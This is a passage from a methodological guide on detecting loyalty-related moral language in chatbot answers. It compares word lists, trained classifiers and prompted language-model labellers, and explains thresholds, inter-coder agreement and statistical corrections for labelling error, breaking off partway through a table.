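The reported results for MoralBERT are only averages. On *MFTCXplain*, CHARM's AUC averaged 0.83 over the ten separate virtue and vice labels, 0.33 higher than MoralBERT's, which puts MoralBERT at about 0.50, no better than guessing. The comparison is hardly fair, because CHARM trained on other tweets from the same dataset, while MoralBERT trained on English tweets and the test set also contains Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Still, it shows that a separate betrayal output isn't necessarily useful.

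The choice of tool can also change a study's conclusions. When Mformer's developers repeated an earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness was prominent with MFD 2.0, but only loyalty was prominent with Mformer. Mformer's result is more plausible given the classifier's accuracy on other texts, but the developers didn't check it by having people label these posts.

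### From Twitter to Reddit and back

A classifier's accuracy on texts like its training texts can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other texts. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025). They trained BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on either the Twitter corpus or the Reddit corpus, then applied each trained classifier to both. The loyalty results for DistilBERT are below; BERT's were almost the same.

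| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Reddit | Reddit | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Reddit | Twitter | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Twitter | Reddit | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The classifier trained on tweets found about half of the loyalty tweets but only 3% of the loyalty comments on Reddit. If 40 of 1,000 Reddit comments were about loyalty, it would find one of them and wrongly flag about one other. A researcher who used it without checking would conclude that people on Reddit almost never talk about loyalty.

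The classifier trained on Reddit transferred much better. Its F1 on tweets was about the same as on Reddit, although well below that of the classifier trained on tweets. Naranbat and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns very specific cues from tweets and something more general from the longer, more varied Reddit comments. Fu and Rizoiu's results also suggest that the Reddit corpus is valuable. When they left it out of CHARM's training data, the average AUC over nine test sets and all foundations fell from 0.83 to 0.63. It fell to 0.70 without the tweets and 0.71 without the news.

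Labeling differences may explain part of the drop from Twitter to Reddit. Naranbat and colleagues seem to have excluded tweets with the separate betrayal label, while the Reddit corpus has one label for both loyalty and betrayal. If so, the classifier was tested on betrayal in Reddit comments without having been trained to detect it. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because even if half of the Reddit loyalty comments were about betrayal and the classifier missed all of them, its recall on the other half would be only 6%.

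The threshold may also be partly responsible. Precision stayed near 0.50 while recall fell sharply. This could happen if the classifier scored Reddit comments too low overall but still ranked them reasonably well. A lower threshold would then recover some of the missed comments. AUC would help check this.

The summary figures obscured the problem. The Twitter-trained classifier's F1 over all labels fell from 0.77 to 0.62, a much smaller drop, because most texts are non-moral and it still labelled nearly all of those correctly. Naranbat and colleagues also proposed a measure of consistency between platforms, on which loyalty scored highest of all the labels, at about 0.97 out of 1. But the measure compares only how often the classifiers apply a label after each transfer, not whether the labels are correct, so two classifiers that never flagged loyalty would get a perfect score.

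One possible remedy is domain-adversarial training. A second classifier tries to guess which corpus each text came from, and training adjusts the encoder to make that guess harder while keeping the moral labels accurate:

encoder loss = moral loss − λ × corpus loss

The researcher chooses λ, the weight given to hiding which corpus a text came from. If the method works, the encoder's vectors no longer show whether a text is a tweet or a Reddit comment, so the moral classifier can't rely on cues that exist only on Twitter. MoralBERT uses this method, as does the framework for combining moral corpora by Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023).

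The method can also remove useful information. In Mformer's training data, 31% of the tweets and 11% of the Reddit comments have a loyalty label, so knowing the source helps predict loyalty. Guo and colleagues weighted the loss to handle such differences. Mformer's developers instead mixed the corpora and trained in the ordinary way, which needs no extra settings and makes it easier to add another source.

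The adversarial method would let a researcher include chatbot answers in training without labelling them for loyalty, because the corpus classifier needs only the source of each text as a label. People would still have to label some answers to find out whether this helped.

### Choosing a threshold

The Mformer paper reports how the threshold affects the classifier's loyalty results on the mixed test set. Each row shows the results of flagging a fixed share of the texts, starting with the highest scores.

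| Share flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

A researcher looking for clear examples of loyalty language to quote could flag the top 5% of texts, where 92% of the flags are correct. Flagging the top 40% or 50% would work better for finding most of the loyalty texts and checking them by hand.

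These precisions apply only where loyalty is as common as in the test set, where the figures imply that about 27% of texts had the label. At the score threshold that flags 20% of the test set, Mformer finds about half of the loyalty texts and wrongly flags about 9% of the others. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them about loyalty, it would correctly flag about 26 and wrongly flag about 83, and its precision would drop from 68% to 24%.

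One way to set the threshold is to use 0.5, which is reasonable if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about 70% of texts with scores near 0.7 have the label. Mformer's scores came fairly close to this on its own test set, but they may not for chatbot answers. Another way is to flag a fixed share of texts, as Mformer's developers did when they treated the highest-scoring 20% of posts as containing a foundation. Fu and Rizoiu chose the threshold with the best F1 for each label on a set of labelled texts, then kept it unchanged for testing.

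Flagging a fixed share of answers works badly for comparing models. If 30% of Model A's answers and 10% of Model B's are about loyalty, flagging the top 20% of each model's answers gives both a rate of 20%. Pooling the answers first preserves some of the difference, but a model's rate then depends on which other models are in the study. It is safer to use the same threshold score for every model, ideally chosen by trying several values on a sample of labelled chatbot answers. The researcher should also report whether a higher or lower threshold changes which model comes first. If it does, the result depends too heavily on the threshold to support a ranking.

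### Long, careful answers

Chatbot answers differ from tweets at least as much as Reddit comments do. Mformer's test on the Moral Integrity Corpus used short moral rules that people wrote about chatbots' replies, not the replies themselves. Its AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 across the moral foundations, and loyalty's was one of the two highest. Mformer's developers found errors in the corpus's labels. For example, the annotator didn't mark "People should unite and fight against terrorism" as loyalty, but Mformer gave it a high loyalty score.

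Length is the most obvious difference. A 150-word answer has about 200 tokens, more than five times the average for Mformer's training texts. In a test on 320 arguments from debate websites, Mformer's AUC was at least 0.81 for every foundation, so somewhat longer texts aren't necessarily a problem. But half of those arguments had 64 tokens or fewer, none had more than 148, and only about 26 were about loyalty.

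Classifiers also have an input limit and ignore any text beyond it. Mformer accepts 510 tokens, or roughly 380 words, which is enough for short advice but not for a long essay. CHARM's limit is 128 tokens, or a little under 100 words. If a 150-word answer weighs both sides and recommends standing by the friend in its last sentence, CHARM will ignore the recommendation. The researcher should count how many answers exceed the limit for each model under study, because the classifier ignores more text from models that write longer answers.

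Splitting answers into sentences avoids the limit but makes false flags more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 9% of unrelated sentences and the errors are independent, a ten-sentence answer with no loyalty in it has a 61% chance of at least one false flag. Averaging the sentence scores can instead hide a sentence that is clearly about loyalty. An answer with one sentence at 0.90 and nine at 0.05 averages only 0.14. Splitting also separates a sentence like "He would do the same for you" from the context that makes it about loyalty. Overlapping passages of two or three sentences are a reasonable compromise, as long as the researcher sets the threshold on passages of the same length.

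Style may matter as much as length. The texts that Mformer scored highest for loyalty include a tweet offering "solidarity and support" to protesters and a Reddit comment about whether criticizing the president is unpatriotic. Both are short, direct and political. A chatbot is more likely to write "You may feel that speaking up would let him down, and that's an understandable worry." This concerns loyalty, but it is tentative, describes someone else's feelings, and contains no obvious loyalty word. A classifier trained mainly on slogans and arguments could easily give it a low score.

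Some models hedge more than others, so a classifier could rank a blunt model above a cautious one that raises loyalty just as often. Paired prompts reduce this problem, as they do for word lists, but the classifier may react to the detail that differs between the prompts. For example, answers to a question about "my friend" will contain "friend" more often than answers about "a coworker I barely know". To check, the researcher can take answers that don't raise loyalty, replace "your coworker" with "your friend", and see how much the scores rise.

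### What classifiers do with negation

An encoder processes "not" and "never" together with the rest of the sentence, so a classifier can learn that they change the meaning. A good AUC is weak evidence that the classifier has learned this. If 5% of loyalty texts depended on a negation, a classifier that ranked those texts below every non-loyalty text but ranked all the others correctly would still have an AUC of 0.95.

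The word-weight model in the results table was trained on text with very common words removed, and standard lists of these words include "not". It still had a loyalty AUC of 0.76, compared with Mformer's 0.83. A classifier can therefore do fairly well on this test without any information about negation, probably because few of the labels depend on it.

How a classifier should score negation also depends on its outputs. "She would betray them" and "She would never betray them" both raise the subject of betrayal, so Mformer should give both a high score. A classifier with separate outputs for loyalty and betrayal should give the first a high betrayal score. The correct score for the second is less clear, because annotators might have labeled it as loyalty, betrayal or both, and the classifier will reproduce their usual choice. Researchers should check the annotation rules before counting its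 score as an error.

Minimal pairs test this directly, and a classifier's scores are worth recording along with its labels. If adding "never" lowers a betrayal score from 0.95 to 0.60, the label at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but the classifier has clearly responded to the negation. "Loyalty is a good reason to keep quiet" and "Loyalty is a poor reason to keep quiet" differ in stance, but both should count as loyalty because these classifiers' training labels record only whether a text expresses the concern, not whether it endorses it. If the first sentence scores higher, the gap is therefore not a measure of endorsement.

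## Using a prompted language model as the labeller

A researcher can give a prompted language model any definition of loyalty without first collecting thousands of labelled texts to train it. The model can also distinguish text that endorses loyalty from text that only mentions it, which Mformer and similar classifiers can't do. However, its labels depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model.

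### Writing the prompt

A labelling prompt needs a definition of loyalty, the text, and an exact output format. The prompt below uses the definition suggested earlier for moral advice.

```
Label an answer to a question. Use this definition:
A reason counts as loyalty if it depends on a tie to a particular
person or group. Condemning the betrayal of such a tie also counts.
Honesty and promises count only if the answer links them to a tie.
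```

mention: does the answer raise loyalty or betrayal as a consideration?
  Ignore passages that only restate the question. (yes, no)
position: what does the answer favor? (loyalty, something else, neither)
pole: which does the answer refer to? (loyalty, betrayal, both)
quote: the shortest passage that supports these labels
If mention is "no", write "none" in the other fields.

The question was: {question}
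The answer to label is: {answer}

Return only JSON with the fields mention, position, pole and quote.
```

The correct labels for "He has betrayed everyone who works there with you. Report him" are "yes", "loyalty" and "betrayal". For "Loyalty should not come before honesty. Report him", they are "yes", "something else" and "loyalty". A prompt that asked only whether loyalty was relevant would produce the same label for both answers. The quote lets a person check a label quickly.

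A yes or no can't be moved to a stricter threshold later. Some providers also return the probability of each possible next token, which a researcher can turn into a score if the prompt asks for 1 or 0:

score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.24 and "0" a probability of 0.72, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.72) = 0.25. Without these probabilities, the researcher can't calculate a useful AUC.

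### One foundation per call or all five together

*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of such prompts. The researchers collected three questionnaires and 13 labelled datasets covering four theories of morals and values; eight of the datasets concern moral foundations. They developed their prompt on the tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that Mformer's developers had used. They tested it on rules from *Social Chemistry 101* and the Moral Integrity Corpus, 320 debate arguments, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and ValEval-MFT, which includes paragraphs written by a language model. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

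One version of the prompt asked about a single foundation per call, and another asked about all five together. The researchers also tried adding definitions, labelled examples, or a request for reasoning before each label. These are the AUCs for loyalty:

| Prompt | Twitter | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foundation per call | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| All five together | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
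| All five, with definitions | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| All five, with examples | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All five, with definitions, examples and reasoning | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Across all five moral foundations, asking the model about them together worked significantly better than asking about one at a time. For loyalty, most of the gain was on Reddit, and there was none on Twitter.

Chen and colleagues think the joint prompt works better because the foundations tend to occur together. In the human labels, loyalty is weakly correlated with sanctity (0.24) and authority (0.21). To test this explanation, they added the model's labels for the other four foundations to the single-foundation prompt. F1 for loyalty on Reddit rose from 0.31 to about 0.39, the smallest gain of the five foundations. The test was useful because the two original prompts also differed in wording. One asked whether the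 text "expresses" a foundation and the other whether it "involves" one, which could have caused some of the difference in their results.

With the joint prompt, the labeller's answer about authority may influence its answer about loyalty, and the labels may then show the two occurring together more often than they do. That would be a problem for a study of which foundations a chatbot combines.

Definitions probably added little because the theory was already in GPT-4o-mini's training data. They seemed to help more with morality as cooperation, a less familiar theory, where the prompt with definitions had the best F1 in four of seven domains. A definition is still worth including if it departs from the usual one. Examples also define the category, so they need to agree with the definition. One MoVa example labels a developer's broken promises to a neighborhood as betrayal, which contradicts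 the definition in the sample prompt above.

The poor result for reasoning may come partly from the metric. Once a model has written that a text has nothing to do with loyalty, it will give "0" a probability close to 1. Many texts then have nearly the same score, which can lower the AUC even if the yes-or-no labels are just as accurate.

The choice of model mattered more than most changes to the prompt. With the joint prompt on Reddit, the loyalty AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.74 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the version with 8 billion. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore work poorly with another.

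### Prompting compared with training

Mformer has an advantage on text from the corpora it was trained on, but for loyalty the size of that advantage varies a lot.

| Tool | Twitter | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| MoVa prompt | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Mformer | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Mformer is far ahead on tweets, slightly ahead on news, and level on Reddit. (Another chart in the paper gives the prompt 0.70 on news, which makes that gap even smaller.)

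On text from other sources, prompted GPT-4o-mini usually did better than Mformer. It scored higher on every foundation for the vignettes and both sets of moral rules, but Mformer stayed slightly ahead for loyalty in the debate arguments, at 0.85 against 0.83. The vignettes are weak evidence because so few of them concern loyalty. All of these datasets were public before GPT-4o-mini came out, so its training data may have included some of the texts or their labels.

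Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on labelled tweets, news and Reddit comments, then applied it to the new sources. Training on 50 or 300 examples often gave worse results than prompting alone, especially for loyalty and sanctity, and results for loyalty were still worse with 3,000. With 30,000 examples, the trained model beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the untrained model with the MoVa prompt was the best tool in 12 of the 20. A few hundred labelled tweets are therefore unlikely to improve a labeller for chatbot answers. The experiment didn't test training on a few hundred labelled chatbot answers, which might help.

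There is much less evidence on how well prompted models label endorsement. ValEval-MFT labels each passage as adhering to a value, opposing it, or unrelated to it. The MoVa prompt was correct for 91% of the edited versions of model-written paragraphs but only 60% of passages based on Moral Stories. On ValueNet, which uses similar labels for a different theory of values, GPT-4o-mini was correct 60% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 64%. These figures all cover more than loyalty, but they suggest that the "position" field in the sample prompt will be less reliable than "mention".

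### Do prompted models miss loyalty that people see?

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, July 2025) reported that prompted models miss most loyalty texts. *Beyond Human Judgment*, by the same researchers (Skorski and Landowska, August 2025), reached the opposite conclusion, that the models miss far fewer than people do. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on the Twitter and Reddit corpora.

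| Claude Sonnet 4 on loyalty | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on Reddit | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Missed on Twitter | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Wrongly flagged on Reddit | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Wrongly flagged on Twitter | 8.3% | 18.7% |

The main difference is how the papers handled disagreement among annotators. In July, a text counted as loyalty if at least one annotator labelled it that way. In August, the researchers used a Bayesian model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each text is to be about loyalty:

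P(loyalty) ∝ share of loyalty texts × product of the annotators' probabilities of giving their labels if the text is about loyalty

The model calculates the same product for "not loyalty" and rescales the two products to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of texts are about loyalty, and each annotator flags half of those texts and 5% of the others. If only one of three annotators flags a text, the loyalty product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, and the "not loyalty" product is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406. The probability of loyalty is then 24%. If two annotators flag it, the probability is 85%. If only one annotator flags a text and the prompted model doesn't, the prompted model makes an error under the July rule but probably not under the August rule.

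A change in the reference labels can't explain the whole reversal, because it doesn't affect how many texts Claude Sonnet 4 flags. The July error rates imply that the model flagged about 14% of the Reddit comments. In August, it flagged 19.5% of the comments that were not about loyalty and most of those that were, so it must have flagged at least 19.5% overall. The prompt or settings probably differed too.

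The August method may also favor the models. It treated the language model as one more annotator, so the model's labels helped determine which answers counted as correct. The Reddit corpus has about 3.4 human annotations per comment and the news data only 1.3 per text, so an extra annotator has considerable influence. The method also estimated that the average person missed 52% of the loyalty comments on Reddit, but careful readers might reasonably disagree about some of those comments.

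Even if the August figures are right, the models' false flags are a problem when the label is rare. People wrongly flagged 5.4% of the Reddit comments that were not about loyalty, while the three main models wrongly flagged 19.5% to 24.8%. If Claude Sonnet 4 made errors at the same rates on 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them about loyalty, it would correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag about 185, a precision of 20%. Becker and colleagues also found many false flags when they had five models look for moral arguments in 150 German passages. Over 35 runs, the models produced 729 false positives, or about 21 per run.

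GPT-4o-mini had a loyalty AUC of 0.82 on Reddit in MoVa, but the July paper found that it missed 89% of loyalty comments in the same corpus. Both results can be true because AUC measures ranking, and a model can rank loyalty comments above the others while still answering "no" to nearly all of them. The prompt also mattered, as GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.14 in the July paper but 0.31 with MoVa's weaker, single-foundation prompt.

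*MFTCXplain* seems to report the least encouraging result. Trager and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 on its tweets in four languages. F1 for the moral labels ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, even though a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of up to three human labels. The task was harder than MoVa's because the models also had to separate virtues from vices, detect hate speech and quote the words behind each label. Each language except Portuguese had only one annotator, so some of the models' errors may be labels that another annotator would have chosen. The scores also combine misses and false positives across all the foundations, so they are poor evidence that models miss loyalty in particular.

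### When the labeller and the author are related

All these studies mainly test labellers on human-written text. In a study of chatbots, the labeller may be the same model that wrote the answers, or a closely related one. This could bias the comparison between authors in two opposing ways.

Using a model to label its own advice could bias its loyalty count in either direction. If the model doesn't treat a duty to coworkers as loyalty when it gives advice, it may not label that duty as loyalty either, which would lower the count. But it may also detect hints of loyalty more easily in its own style of hedged advice than in another model's, which would raise the count.

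Both effects are plausible, but none of these studies measured either one for loyalty labels. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on blind spots. It compared people's and models' judgments, and the reasons for them, on 500 moral scenarios. The models often agreed with the majority of people but emphasized different reasons, such as harm, promise-keeping or respect. These differences appeared across several model families, so switching to another company's labeller might not remove a shared error. But the models were judging scenarios, and it may be easier to correct a labeller by giving it a clear definition than to change its moral judgments.

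A researcher can check for favoritism by having two models from different companies label each other's answers as well as their own. The percentages below are invented mention rates.

| Author | Labelled by Model A | Labelled by Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 34% | 28% |
| Model B | 25% | 27% |

Model A's labels put the rate of loyalty mentions nine percentage points higher in Model A's answers than in Model B's, while Model B's labels put it one point higher. A labeller that applied the loyalty label more readily would raise both models' rates by a similar amount, so the eight-point difference suggests that the labels depend on which model wrote the answer. The difference doesn't show which labeller is wrong, and finding errors that both labellers share would require human labels, because those errors don't appear in the table.

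Provider updates are a separate risk because a company can change or withdraw the model behind a service, and labels from March and September may then not be comparable. The evidence for this is indirect. MoVa's loyalty AUC stayed at 0.72 in five repeated runs on the same version of GPT-4o-mini, so run-to-run variation was tiny. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini shows that switching to another model from the same company can have a much larger effect. A researcher can detect a change by recording the exact version and regularly relabelling a fixed set of answers. Running a downloaded open model prevents silent updates.

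Content filters can also prevent some texts from being labelled. In an additional test for the August paper, OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10% of the tweets. If one chatbot discusses violence more openly than another, a filter could remove more of its answers. The researcher should count rejections separately for each author.

### Choosing among the three tools

A word list is the best choice for research questions about word use, such as whether a new version of a chatbot uses "loyal" and "betray" more often. It also suits collections too large for slower methods, and studies that others must be able to repeat exactly. It is a poor choice for finding loyalty in advice, where many relevant sentences contain no listed word.

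A trained classifier is better than a prompted language model when the text closely resembles the classifier's training data. For tweets, Mformer's loyalty AUC of 0.87 is a strong reason to prefer it to a prompt. A trained classifier also suits a long-running study, because its weights stay fixed and the researcher can apply the same threshold to its scores throughout. For chatbot answers, it becomes more attractive if the researcher can label a few thousand of them for training.

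A prompted labeller is usually the best starting point for chatbot advice, especially if the study needs to label endorsement or pole (loyalty versus betrayal), or uses a special definition. Price is rarely an obstacle. At GPT-4o-mini's price in April 2025, labelling 800 answers with a prompt of about 500 tokens each would have cost less than ten cents. Where possible, the labeller should come from a different model family than the models that wrote the answers. People also need to label a sample of the same answers to estimate the labeller's errors.

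Two people can reasonably code a single study of 800 answers by hand. Automatic labelling becomes worthwhile when the study covers twenty models, or when the researcher wants to repeat it with every new release.

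## Checking the scores by hand and correcting the totals

Whichever tool does the scoring, people need to label a sample of each model's answers by hand. The researcher can then use the tool's errors in that sample to correct the model's total.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

Suppose a tool has labelled 2,000 answers from one model and flagged 200 of them for loyalty. The researcher first draws 200 answers at random. Only about 20 of these will be flagged, which is too few to measure precision, so the researcher adds 80 more flagged answers, also chosen at random. The sample then has about 100 flagged answers and about 180 unflagged ones.

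After doing the same for every model, the researcher shuffles all the sampled answers together and removes the model names and the tool's labels. Two people then independently label each answer using the study's coding scheme. A coder who knows that the tool flagged an answer may look harder for loyalty in it, which would make the tool seem more precise than it is.

The extra flagged answers make loyalty look too common in the sample, so each answer needs a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. The sample includes half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the unflagged ones, so each flagged answer has a weight of two and each unflagged answer has a weight of ten. The hand labels in this example are invented.

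| | Labelled by hand | About loyalty | Weight | Estimated loyalty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 of 200 | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 180 of 1,800 | 9 | 10 | 90 |

The estimated total is 230 loyalty answers, or 11.5% of the 2,000. Precision is 70%, and recall is 140 / 230, or 61%. The false-positive rate, the share of unrelated answers that the tool flags, is 60 / 1,770, or 3.4%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 70 / 79, or 89%, and the false-positive rate 15%.

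The recall estimate depends heavily on how many loyalty answers the tool missed. The coders found nine. If they had found five, recall would be 74%, and if they had found thirteen, it would be 52%.

### Measuring agreement between the coders

The researcher should measure agreement before the coders discuss any answers. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each coder had handed out the same number of loyalty labels at random:

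kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa can be low for a rare category even when the coders mostly agree. In the two invented samples below, the coders disagree about 12 of 200 answers.

| | Loyalty is rare | Loyalty is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say loyalty | 4 | 94 |
| Only the first coder does | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second coder does | 6 | 6 |
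| Neither does | 184 | 94 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Expected agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

When loyalty is rare and each of two coders applies the label to 5% of answers, the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. The coders can then exceed chance by at most 9.5 percentage points.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some see it as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the criticism that coders don't guess the way kappa assumes, and that kappa tends to underestimate agreement on rare categories. One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement no matter how common the category was.

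AC1's stability can be misleading for loyalty. Suppose two coders each label five of 200 answers as loyalty but never choose the same one. They agree on 95% of the sample, and AC1 is also about 0.95. Kappa is −0.03, which describes their agreement about loyalty much better. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, with a negative kappa and an AC1 close to the observed agreement.

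The researcher should publish all four counts along with kappa, and can also report positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared loyalty labels divided by all the loyalty labels the coders gave. In the sample where loyalty is rare, this is 8 / 20, or 40%, so the coders mostly agree about which answers have nothing to do with loyalty but often disagree about the rest.

Published corpora show the same difficulty. Trager and colleagues found mostly low kappas for their Reddit comments, but medium to high agreement when they used a version of kappa that adjusts for rarity. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that annotators of the Twitter corpus agreed noticeably less about loyalty than about care or fairness. If positive agreement is as low as 40%, the coders probably need clearer instructions and a fresh sample before anyone uses their labels to judge a tool.

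### Settling disagreements

The coders can settle disagreements by discussion, or a third person can decide. Reviewing only the disagreements can miss errors the coders share, such as an indirect appeal to loyalty that both overlooked. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes also sending the third person some of the agreed answers, chosen at random with a known probability. A researcher might send every disagreement and one in ten of the agreed answers, then give each reviewed agreement a weight of ten.

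The method uses the reviewed answers to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the tool. In experiments, it reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the reviewed answers alone, as long as the original coders' labels were informative. The method treats the third person's decision as correct, which for a concept like loyalty means correct under the study's own definition, since there is no outside fact to check it against.

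### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Precision and recall need separate estimates for each model. Suppose Model A raises loyalty in 10% of its answers, usually in plain words, and the tool finds 90% of those answers. Model B raises it in 14% of its answers but hedges more, and the tool finds only half of them. The tool also wrongly flags 3% of the other answers from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
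|---|---|---|
| Answers about loyalty | 10% | 14% |
| Correctly flagged | 0.10 × 0.9 = 9.0% | 0.14 × 0.5 = 7.0% |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.90 × 0.03 = 2.7% | 0.86 × 0.03 = 2.6% |
| All flagged | 11.7% | 9.6% |

The tool ranks Model A above Model B for loyalty, although Model B raises it more often. A recall of 0.5 is realistic. When Trager and colleagues trained BERT on the Twitter corpus, its recall for loyalty was 0.52 on other tweets and 0.23 on Reddit comments.

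The correction follows from the way the flagged rate arises:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The corrected rate is (0.117 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) = 0.10 for Model A and (0.0958 − 0.03) / (0.5 − 0.03) = 0.14 for Model B. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if recall is higher than the false-positive rate.

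Correcting both models with the same error rates would not fix the ranking, because the correction subtracts the same number from each model's rate and divides the results by the same number. With an average recall of 0.7, the corrected rates are 13.0% for Model A and 9.8% for Model B, so the false gap grows from 2.1 percentage points to 3.2.

This has happened with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. A third model, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were correct, and its judgments put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close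 to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies.) The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, and no correction formula can make up for that.

Recall must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged rate. If the coders measured recall on sentences, it can't correct the share of whole answers that the tool flags.

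### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × p(1 − p)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − p)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n answers, t is the corrected rate, r is recall and p is the false-positive rate. The coders labelled m₁ answers as loyalty and m₀ as something else. The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

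Poor recall magnifies errors because the correction divides by recall minus the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.03, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 1.1 points in the corrected rate if recall is 0.9, 2.1 points if it is 0.5, and 5.9 points if it is 0.2. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge with a recall of about 0.2 that reported no defects in one set of conversations, but a rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

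Suppose the tool labels 10,000 answers from each model, and people label another 500 random answers from each. If the samples match the true rates, the corrected rate is 10% ± 2.0 points for Model A and 14% ± 4.7 points for Model B. The difference is 4 ± 5.1 points, so the researcher can't tell which model brings up loyalty more often.

For Model B, the researcher would get a better estimate by ignoring the tool and using only the hand labels. Of the 500 hand-labelled answers, 14% are about loyalty, with a margin of error of only 3.0 points. The correction does worse because it uses the hand labels only to estimate the tool's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled answers were about loyalty. Ignoring that number helps when loyalty is more common in the hand-labelled set than in the full collection. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works in that case, provided the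 tool's error rates are the same in both.

The formula also treats every answer as independent, which is wrong if each model gave ten answers to the same dilemma. A bootstrap solves this by repeatedly drawing whole dilemmas at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for reviews of 82 scientific papers, redrawing whole papers 10,000 times, varying the tool's estimated error rates in each round, and taking the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval. If the two models being compared answered the same dilemmas, each round should use the same draw of dilemmas for both.

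### Combining a few hand labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the hand labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the tool's rate on the large collection and subtract the tool's average error on the hand-labelled sample:

estimate = tool's rate on the collection − (tool's rate on the sample − hand-labelled rate on the sample)

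In Model B's sample, people find loyalty in 14% of the answers and the tool flags 9.6%. The tool's figure is 4.4 points too low, so the estimate for the whole collection is 9.6% + 4.4 points, or 14%. The method doesn't need separate figures for recall and the false-positive rate, and it never divides by a small number.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the tool's labels count:

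estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (tool's rate on the collection − tool's rate on the sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the hand labels, and with λ = 1, it is the same as the original method's estimate. The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero for a useless tool.

The table shows the 95% margins, in percentage points, for the example with 10,000 automatic labels and 500 hand labels per model.

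| Method | Model A (10%) | Model B (14%) | Difference (4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | ± 2.6 | ± 3.0 | ± 4.0 |
| Correction with recall and false-positive rate | ± 2.0 | ± 4.7 | ± 5.1 |
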